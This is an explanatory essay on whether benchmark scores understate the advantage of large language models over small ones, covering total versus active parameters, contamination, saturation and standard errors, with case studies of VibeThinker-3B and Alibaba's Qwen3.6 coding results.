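# Do benchmarks understate the advantage of large language models over small ones?

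## The claim, and how a benchmark can miss a difference

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems and score each model by the percentage it solves. Large models generally score higher than small ones, but there are exceptions. VibeThinker-3B, a very small model, matches far larger ones on contest problems, while GPT-4.5, a very large one, had modest scores. Many users and researchers still believe that large models are better in ways the scores do not show.

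### Two ways to count the size of a model

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model combines them with its input, layer by layer, to compute a probability for each possible next token. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. Most of the largest current models are instead mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token. The layer then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores.

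The size of a mixture-of-experts model can therefore be measured by its total parameters or by its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The active count is smaller because the router picks only 16 of the 896 experts for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. A dense model with 32 billion parameters is larger than that model by active count, but about a twelfth of its size by total count.

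Whether total or active parameters matter more seems to depend on the skill. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of small research models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts. Adding experts raises the total parameter count without changing the active count. Scores on trivia questions rose steadily as the total grew. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell, and models with more active parameters reached higher peak scores. Neither extra training by trial and error nor more computation at answer time removed this pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that, across released mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in knowledge of facts and active parameters for 41%.

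OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither number for their main models. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from what it has memorised. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) gives lower bounds for 21 closed models, and Li gives ranges that extend about threefold in either direction. A parameter count for a closed model is a guess unless the developer has confirmed it.

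### Why size is hard to isolate

Even an exact parameter count would not isolate the effect of size, because small and large models differ in many other ways. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, the correlation between score and total parameters was 0.82 across nine open-weight models, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Kimi K3 by 3.5 points because of further training, though both have 2.8 trillion parameters, and one DeepSeek model beat three models in the trillion-parameter range despite having about half as many parameters.

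Release date matters a great deal. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated from five widely used benchmarks that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months. If that trend held for a year, a new model would match a year-old one twelve times its size, and a comparison of the two would largely measure a year of better data and methods. (Some of the trend may itself come from developers training towards those same benchmarks.)

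Then there is distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it:

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion active | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
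| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

MATH and AIME consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model trails its teacher by 4.5 points on MATH, 22.4 on GPQA and 24.3 on AIME. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation had transferred nearly all of the teacher's ability.

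Differences in reasoning length also complicate the comparison. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which takes computation very roughly proportional to its active parameters times the tokens written. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 30,000 tokens therefore uses about three times as much computation as a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 300. If the two tie, the small model has compensated for its size by writing more. A fair test of size would hold training data, date, distillation and reasoning length fixed, and hardly any public comparison does this.

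### Three versions of the claim

People who say that benchmarks understate the advantage of large models can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

*Benchmarks put models in the wrong order.* In this version of the claim, a small model outscores a large one that is better at the skill being tested. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the small model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. The claim gains support if the large model moves ahead on new questions of the same kind, or after both models have had the same preparation, and loses support if the small model stays ahead.

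In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs the same way before the extra training and 88% after it (Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76). After the extra training, a single factor, which tracked the computation used in initial training, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This is good evidence that unequal preparation makes rankings differ between benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about very large models, because the largest in the study had 14 billion parameters, and about ordinary use, because most people use models without extra training.

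*Benchmarks rank models correctly but understate the gap between them.* If so, the gap should widen when testers measure the same skill with harder, longer or new tasks. A gap that stays the same under all those changes would count against the claim.

*Benchmarks cover the wrong skills.* The scores may measure contest mathematics accurately while the advantage of large models lies in some other skill. A test of that skill would support the claim if size predicted the score and newer small models failed to catch up. If small models do just as well as large ones on the test, the claim fails for that skill.

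Li's study is a case of this kind. It uses 1,400 questions about facts that a model either has stored or has not, at seven levels of obscurity, down to the research field of little-cited computer scientists. Across 100 open-weight models, scores rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero; the trend that Xiao and colleagues described would predict 0.0129. Li concludes that benchmarks "have stopped measuring the part of scaling that cannot compress". One reason for caution is that Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed, which builds some of the link between score and capability into the test. The flat trend over time is harder to explain this way. Still, a model with web access can look up many such facts, so the practical value of storing them is debatable.

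### How a gap can disappear from the scores

There are six common ways for a real difference to vanish. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Saturation is the simplest way a benchmark can miss a difference. Suppose a large model solves 99 of 100 easy problems and a small one solves 98. On 100 hard problems they would solve 70 and 40, but a benchmark with only the easy problems doesn't show that gap.

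Contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a small model can solve 60% of a test's 100 problems unaided, but it has already seen 50 of them with their answers. It gets those 50 right plus 30 of the rest, and ties with a large model that solves 80 without having seen any. Developers can check for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this when the training data are private. Contamination can also inflate the large model's score, because larger models can memorise more, so finding it does not show which of the two scores is inflated.

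A developer can also train a model for a benchmark without including any of its questions in the training data. For example, a small model trained on 100,000 generated problems in the benchmark's style might score 85% on the benchmark but 55% on textbook problems of the same difficulty. Epoch AI noted as a caveat in 2025 that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, but it did not measure the effect.

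A benchmark that covers a narrow range of tasks can miss a difference between two models even if neither was trained specially for it. Suppose a large model and a small one each write 90 of 100 short Python functions correctly, but a user needs to find faults in an old program with no documentation. The large model might succeed at that job 70 times in 100 and the small one 30.

A benchmark can understate the difference between two models if its tasks are too short. If a large model gets 99% of single steps right and a small one 96%, a one-step test shows a gap of three points. On a twenty-step task, the large model would succeed 82% of the time and the small one 44%, assuming errors are independent and can't be repaired.

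Finally, a prompt may suit one model better than another. For example, a grading program might accept an answer only in a box on the last line, a format the small model learned in training. If the large model solves 90 problems but puts ten of the answers in ordinary sentences, it scores 80. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts masked the ability of large models on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers reversed the order of large and small models.

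### Score points are not units of ability

A model that scores 98% on a benchmark beats one that scores 96% by two points, and it makes half as many errors. A model that scores 52% also beats one that scores 50% by two points, but it makes only 4% fewer errors. Whether the difference in points or in errors is more useful depends on the job. For someone who checks every answer anyway, going from 96% to 98% saves little work. A company that lets a model process 10,000 orders unattended would have 200 mistakes to fix instead of 400.

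Counting errors can also mislead near the top of the scale. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a flawless model scores 98%, so the score can't show how far above 98% a model's true accuracy is.

Whether a gap "looks too small" depends partly on the unit. In the saturation example, the gap grew from one point on the easy problems to 30 on the hard ones, yet the large model made half as many errors as the small one both times. The easy test showed almost none of the difference when measured in points but all of it when measured as a ratio of errors, although one error against two is weak evidence. So a finding that the gap widened on a harder test means little unless we know the unit.

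### The error in a score

A score also contains luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically lies from the one the model would get on the whole pool of questions. For a model that scores 77% on 500 questions, it is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500) = 0.0188, or about 1.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 73.3% to 80.7%.

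A comparison involves two such errors. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for the difference, so two models near 77% must differ by more than five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question is better, because models tend to miss the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as that of a single score. This lowers the threshold to 3.7 points. Running each model several times and averaging its answers can lower it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points with neither method and at 2 to 4 points with both.

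Whether a gap between two models' scores could be luck can depend on which questions each model fails, which the published percentages don't show. Suppose a small model scores 96% and a large one 98% on 500 questions, so the small model fails 20 and the large one fails 10. If the large model's ten failures are all among the small model's twenty, the models differ on ten questions, and the large model is right on all of them. If the models were equally good, luck would produce a split that one-sided about once in 500 tries. If the failures don't overlap at all, the models differ on 30 questions, and the large model is right on 20 of them. Luck would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

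The simple formula can understate the standard error. Questions that share a passage of text are not independent, and Miller found that the true standard error on one reading test was three times the naive figure. When another AI model grades the answers, its quirks add more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found naive standard errors 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications.

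### Perhaps the scores are right

A simpler explanation for the mismatch between scores and reputations is that the reputations are wrong. People usually know which model they are using and which one costs more. They try a handful of tasks, different ones for each model, and remember the spectacular successes and failures. By the formula above, someone who tries 20 tasks and sees 70% succeed has a standard error of about ten points, even without any prejudice. A personal impression is like a very small benchmark with no fixed scoring rule, so it seems odd to trust it over a benchmark with 500 questions.

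Direct comparisons give this some support. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, though that is a guess. Epoch AI also thinks the 56% figure makes the mini models look a bit better than they are, since they do quite a bit worse on some other benchmarks. If most voters ask questions that both models handle well, the vote is saturated like any other easy test.

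The sceptic can also object that if a believer in large models explains every tied score by saying the test failed to detect a difference, no result could count against the belief. A difference that no test can detect may not exist, and a buyer would have no reason to pay for it. But models that tie on existing tests may still differ on others, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a change in procedure can reveal a ranking that ordinary scores obscure. The believer should have to name a task on which the large model will win, and then run it. Until then, a tie on 500 questions, with a margin of error of nearly four points, is compatible with a real difference but isn't evidence of one.

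## A three-billion-parameter model that matches far larger ones on contest problems

The Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a dense language model with 3 billion parameters, in June 2026. The model scores about as well on contest mathematics as some open-weight models with more than 200 times as many parameters, but trails them by 12 to 17 points on difficult science questions. These results make it a good test case for the claim that contest scores hide the advantage of size.

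Weibo had tried the approach seven months earlier on a model half as large. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for the original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion total parameters. The model Weibo started from had scored 6.7%. The extra training cost $7,800, not counting the cost of the starting model. The developers acknowledged that their model was considerably behind large models in general knowledge, and at the time they expected better methods to close the gap.

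### How Weibo trained the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and first trained it to imitate stronger models. They collected mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with tests, and rewrote these into many new problems. Stronger models, which the developers do not name, then solved each problem several times. For the rewritten problems, the developers treated the most common answer as correct. Weibo filtered out bad solutions and trained the small model to reproduce the rest, including the reasoning. A second round used only hard problems, which had solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and which VibeThinker-1.5B failed in at least six of eight attempts.

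Next came reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempted each problem several times while a program checked the results, by comparing final answers in mathematics and by running tests in programming. Training then made the reasoning behind correct attempts more probable. Weibo gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts, the weight is

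w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(2p) + (1−p) ln(2(1−p))

and γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves in four of eight attempts has a weight of 1, and one that it solves in seven of eight has a weight of 0.73. Problems that it always or never solves teach it nothing, because there is no contrast between good and bad attempts.

Weibo ran this process on mathematics, then programming, then science. Since training on one subject can damage skill in another, the developers saved a copy of the model after each stage, collected correct solutions from all the copies, and trained a single model on them, which they call self-distillation. They favoured correct solutions that the model still gave a low probability, since it had more to learn from those. A last stage rewarded the model for following instructions, such as using a required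 keyword or giving the right number of items.

The unnamed teacher models were probably much larger than 3 billion parameters. If so, VibeThinker's scores are evidence that a small model can learn this skill from larger ones, but not that large models are unnecessary. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Weibo did not publish controlled tests of every training stage, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed to the gain.

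### The scores beside those of larger models

The table shows scores on four of the ten benchmarks that Xu and colleagues reported. LiveCodeBench and OJBench consist of contest programming problems, and OJBench is harder. GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
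| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not public | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

On AIME 2026, VibeThinker ties with DeepSeek V3.2 and beats Gemini 3 Pro by 2.6 points. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and all four large models in the table score between 91.7 and 95.8. The test is close to saturation, so it can hardly rank models at this level.

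Other mathematics contests separate the models better. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament problems, VibeThinker scored 89.3, DeepSeek V3.2 90.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 97.5. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, the scores were 76.4, 78.3 and 83.1. With 400 problems, the standard error is about two points. VibeThinker may therefore be as good as DeepSeek V3.2 at contest mathematics, but the 6.7-point gap between it and Gemini 3 Pro, which does not show up on AIME, is hard to attribute to chance.

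The comparison is loose because Weibo tested only its own model and took the other models' scores from their developers' reports and public leaderboards. For VibeThinker, it averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem and allowed responses up to the model's maximum length. Other developers may have used different prompts, limits and grading programs. Raschka also notes the lack of a shared test set-up. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but a 20-point difference is unlikely to come from the set-up alone.

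Weibo also reports a higher AIME score of 97.1, achieved by using more computation on each problem. The model writes 32 solutions, picks five important claims from each, and checks them itself. Each solution gets a vote equal to the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power. If four of five claims pass, the vote counts for 0.8⁵, or about a third of a full vote. The answer with the highest vote total wins. Before counting the checks, the 32 attempts take roughly as much computation as one equally long attempt by a dense model with 96 billion parameters. Raschka sensibly keeps this score separate from the ordinary one.

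### Fresh contest problems

To test the model on new problems, Xu and colleagues used eight programming contests that LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and each model made four independent attempts at every problem in Python. An attempt succeeded only if its program passed all the hidden tests. VibeThinker succeeded on 123 of its 128 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on all 128, Gemini 3 Flash on 124, GPT-5.2 on 122, Claude Opus 4.6 on 111 and GLM-5 on 98.

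This is good evidence that VibeThinker can solve new problems of a familiar type. Passing 96% of submissions would be very hard using stored answers to old contests. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* placed the contests after the end of training, but Xu and colleagues give no end date, so this is less certain than the article suggested. Still, they published only 15 days after the last contest, which left little time to train on the problems.

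The ranking is much weaker evidence. Each model's 128 submissions covered only 32 problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In one contest, eight of the 14 models passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions, as would happen if each failed all four attempts at one hard problem. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 12 more submissions than VibeThinker, and 11 of these came from two contests, where as few as three problems could account for them. The difference between the two models is 9.4 points, with a standard error of 5.8 if the eight contests are treated as a sample of all the contests LeetCode might have held. Luck in the choice of contests could plausibly explain this difference.

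GLM-5's result is also odd. It trails VibeThinker by almost 20 points on these contests but leads by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, which tests much the same skill. This may be because the models ran with different amounts of reasoning. Xu and colleagues mention a public LeetCode ranking of language models as a source of data but do not say how long each rival could reason before answering.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would cover only one kind of programming. A LeetCode problem states exactly what the program must do, fits on one page and needs only a short answer. Much paid programming involves finding the right place to make a change in a large body of existing code, running tools, and recovering from mistakes over many steps. Raschka notes that, according to its model card, VibeThinker was not trained to call tools or to work as a programming agent. Its 123 against Claude Opus 4.6's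 111 therefore does not show that it would be a better programming assistant.

### Harder programming problems

VibeThinker also trails Gemini 3 Pro in contest programming, by 7.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 20.2 points on OJBench. The ratio of failures is no larger on OJBench, where VibeThinker fails 1.5 times as often as Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 1.6 times on LiveCodeBench. These results therefore support the view that easy tests understate the advantage of large models only if the advantage is measured in points.

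VibeThinker and DeepSeek V3.2 score almost the same on LiveCodeBench, at 80.2 and 80.8, but DeepSeek leads by 9.8 points on OJBench. VibeThinker fails 1.03 times as often as DeepSeek on LiveCodeBench and 1.19 times as often on OJBench. Someone who looked only at LiveCodeBench would have missed this difference, even though both benchmarks test the same skill.

It is less clear that size causes the difference. On OJBench, VibeThinker beats two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 (25.4) and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (32.5). The models that beat VibeThinker by a wide margin, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are all newer than those two, so better training may explain part of their lead.

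### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides abilities by how they use parameters. On this view, reasoning about problems with checkable answers relies on a few reusable operations that fit in a small model: searching for a solution, checking it against the conditions, correcting errors, and combining steps. Factual knowledge has no such reusable core, so each fact takes up its own space. Knowing when one university opened, for example, doesn't help a model give the founding date of another. *VibeThinker 3B*, WeiboAI's model card, groups general conversation and the understanding of unusual situations with factual knowledge.

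In 2025 Xu and colleagues expected better methods to close the knowledge gap, but by 2026 they hypothesized that the gap results from model size.

Laboratory measurements support the part about facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the training data contained. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and a university drawn from 300 takes about 8. A whole biography takes roughly 47 bits, not counting the name. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to predict the biographies as well as it did.

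The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. Their depth and width hardly affected the figure. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold 6 billion bits, enough for more than 100 million of the invented biographies, and a 671-billion-parameter model can hold 1.3 trillion bits. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much.

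Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The two studies used different data and methods, so their estimates need not agree. Both found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is what matters for the hypothesis.

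These figures are upper limits, and a real model can fall far below them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts it saw 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting a website's name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A small model trained on clean data could therefore store more facts than a larger one trained on poor data.

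In Li's 2026 test of obscure facts, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the scores of released models. On that trend, a 3-billion-parameter model should score about 37 points below one with 671 billion. When Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, longer reasoning added only 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact, but it can't supply one that the model never stored.

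### What the science questions measure

Xu and colleagues' own evidence about knowledge comes mainly from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark they describe as knowledge-heavy. VibeThinker scored 70.2 on it and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9, a gap they treat as what their hypothesis predicts.

In their own table, Qwen3.5-4B, which has only a third more parameters than VibeThinker, scored 76.2 on GPQA-Diamond. On Li's trend, going from 3 to 4 billion parameters should add about two points on a test of facts, but the gap here is six. With 198 questions, the standard error is a little over three points, so chance could account for some of the difference. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9, within a point of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 48 times as many. If GPQA-Diamond mainly measured stored facts, it would be strange for those two models to score so similarly.

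Li's data suggest that GPQA-Diamond relies heavily on reasoning, and Li classifies it that way. Across 30 open-weight models, parameter count explained 52% of the variation in GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 90% of the variation in scores on Li's own questions. At a fixed model size, GPQA-Diamond scores also rose by about 24 points a year, while scores on purely factual tests hardly changed. Some GPQA-Diamond questions surely need specialist knowledge, but a low score is poor evidence that a model has no capacity left to store facts.

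Training probably explains much of VibeThinker's shortfall against Qwen3.5-4B. Weibo started from an older model that specialised in programming, then trained it mostly on problems with checkable answers. VibeThinker leads Qwen3.5-4B by 10 points on AIME 2026 and by 18 on LiveCodeBench. The two small models would be expected to have such opposite strengths if their developers had prepared them for different tasks.

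The other half of the hypothesis, that reasoning fits into a small model, has stronger support, but the OJBench results count against it. VibeThinker scores 10 to 20 points below the best large models there, even though the problems have checkable answers and clear rules, the conditions under which a small model should keep up. It is somewhat plausible that more training would close the gap, since the LiveCodeBench score rose from 51.1 to 80.2 between Weibo's two models. But Weibo doubled the size and improved the training at the same time, so we don't know which caused the rise.

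A proper test would apply the same training to starting models of, say, 3, 30 and 300 billion parameters from one family. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should be close on new contest problems and far apart on obscure facts.

### Overfitting, and tests by outsiders

Some people who tried VibeThinker suspected it had overfitted, meaning it had learned the peculiarities of contest problems rather than how to reason in general. This suspicion has two versions, and the evidence for each is different.

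The stronger version is that the model memorised test answers. Weibo removed training items that shared sequences of words with the benchmarks. This catches copies but can miss reworded problems, and Weibo produced much of its data by rewording problems. The results on newer tests are more reassuring. The model scored higher on AIME 2026 (94.3) than on AIME 2025 (91.4), which had been public for a year longer, and it did well on the LeetCode contests.

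The weaker version is that Weibo trained the model for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. This is true, and the developers say so. The clearest sign is the model's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test that checks whether answers obey explicit constraints. VibeThinker scored 74.5, Gemini 3 Pro 70.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 58.0. Weibo's last stage of training had rewarded the model for satisfying constraints that a program could check. That is a much more plausible explanation for the result than a 3-billion-parameter model understanding what users want better than Claude Opus 4.5 does.

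One outside test suggests that VibeThinker's skill is narrow. On WeiboAI's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user posted results for 80 logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which attributes. VibeThinker got 54 right on the first try. Its accuracy was 85% after retries for badly formatted answers, counting as correct three answers that never reached the right format. That was about level with a compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B. The developers asked whether compression had hurt VibeThinker, but the user found that even the uncompressed version did not beat the Qwen model.

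This test was informal, and with 80 puzzles the standard error is about four points. It is still relevant because the puzzles need hardly any factual knowledge and have checkable answers. If VibeThinker's general reasoning matched that of the best large models, it should have beaten a compressed 4-billion-parameter model that it leads by 10 points on AIME 2026.

Xu and colleagues published no scores for agent work, plain recall of facts or open-ended questions, and they say their result does not extend to broad knowledge or general instructions. Li's trend is a firm reason to expect a large gap in recall of facts. Agent work is harder to predict. VibeThinker would probably do badly at it now, but that would be weak evidence about size, because a large model that had never learned to call tools would probably do badly too.

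## Small and large models from one developer: the Qwen coding results

Comparing two models from one developer avoids some of the problems with the VibeThinker results, because the same team usually tests both models the same way. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, it beat the company's previous open-weight flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on every major coding benchmark. The older model is a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The smaller model scored 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 53.5 against 50.9 on SWE-bench Pro, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

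The smaller model scored higher than one fifteen times its size, but it is also newer and uses more parameters for each token.

### What the three tests ask a model to do

All three benchmarks test models as agents. An agent repeatedly gives a command, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A program called a harness passes the commands and results between the model and the computer.

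SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a user's report of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing that worked before. Human programmers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Most tasks need only a small change, often in one file.

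SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, works the same way but has larger tasks. A typical solution changes about 100 lines across several files, and the projects use several programming languages. Alibaba used the 731 public tasks after correcting some that it considered faulty.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which the model carries out by typing commands on an isolated computer. The model might have to compile old software, configure a server or recover a damaged file. Tests check the final result, so the model can use any method. Alibaba allowed three hours per task and averaged the scores from five runs.

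### Luck, age and active parameters

QXA's *Qwen3.6-27B*, a copy of Alibaba's model card, includes two more models that help separate the possible causes. Qwen3.5-27B has the same number of parameters as the new model but is from the older generation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is from the new generation but is a mixture of experts, with only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
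|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 51.5 |
| SkillsBench | 27.2 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 28.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 65.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| SimpleVQA | 56.0 | 67.1 | 56.1 | 58.9 |

SkillsBench is another test of agents. SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 285 subjects, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions written by specialists, and SimpleVQA has short factual questions about pictures.

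None of the three headline leads is convincing alone. The one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is five tasks out of 500, and the standard error is nearly two points. The 2.6-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is about one and a half standard errors. The 6.8-point lead on Terminal-Bench is six tasks out of 89, with a standard error of about five points for a single run and somewhat less for an average of five runs. Still, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher in all ten rows of agent results in Alibaba's table, and its 18-point lead on SkillsBench is too large to attribute to chance, so it is probably the better coding agent of the two.

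The difference in age explains most of that. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 series in February 2026, two months before Qwen3.6-27B. In those two months, the score of its 27-billion-parameter model rose by 17.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 21 on SkillsBench. Within the older generation, going from 27 to 397 billion parameters added 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 on SkillsBench. The older 27-billion-parameter model beat the 397-billion-parameter one on two of the ten rows, by less than half a point each time, and tied on a third.

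The Qwen3.5 models score almost the same on the two SWE-bench tests. The larger one leads by 1.2 points on Verified and trails by 0.3 on Pro. The gap on Terminal-Bench suggests that size made a fairly large difference, which the SWE-bench scores alone would not show. That gap is only about two standard errors, though, so it is decent evidence but not proof.

The dense design also favours the smaller model, which has about 1.6 times as many active parameters as the 397-billion-parameter one.

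Comparing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with Qwen3.6-27B gives some idea of how much active parameters matter. The 35B model has slightly more total parameters but a ninth as many active ones. It trails by about four points on each SWE-bench test, 7.8 on Terminal-Bench and 19.5 on SkillsBench. On SuperGPQA it trails by only 1.3 points, and on SimpleVQA it leads by 2.8. This pattern fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that active parameters matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. Alibaba may also have trained the two models differently, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But it suggests that the 397-billion-parameter model was at a disadvantage in coding that isn't apparent from its total size.

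A model's agent score also depends on its set-up, including the harness it runs in. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a developer's write-up, reports Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Qwen3.6-27B of 42.7% in a harness called Pi, 34.8% in Codex CLI and 24.7% in OpenHands. Alibaba got 59.3% with a harness called Terminus 2. The developer's runs don't refute Alibaba's figure, because they ran each test only once, used compressed versions of the model and set tighter limits on its reasoning. The developer didn't test the 397-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether its score would have dropped as much.

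### Where the larger model still leads

The rest of Alibaba's table differs considerably from the coding results. The 397-billion-parameter model leads on all four tests listed under knowledge, six of the eight under science and reasoning, and 12 of the 16 image and video tests for which both models have scores. Many of these leads are a point or two. The larger ones are mostly on tests of broad knowledge: 4.4 points on SuperGPQA, 4.7 on HLE and 11 on SimpleVQA.

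SuperGPQA has more than 26,000 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 4.4 points. The newer generation scored 17.7 points higher than the older one on Terminal-Bench but only 0.1 higher on SimpleVQA, and scores on HLE and SuperGPQA barely changed. Li similarly found that newer models did no better on obscure facts than older models of the same size.

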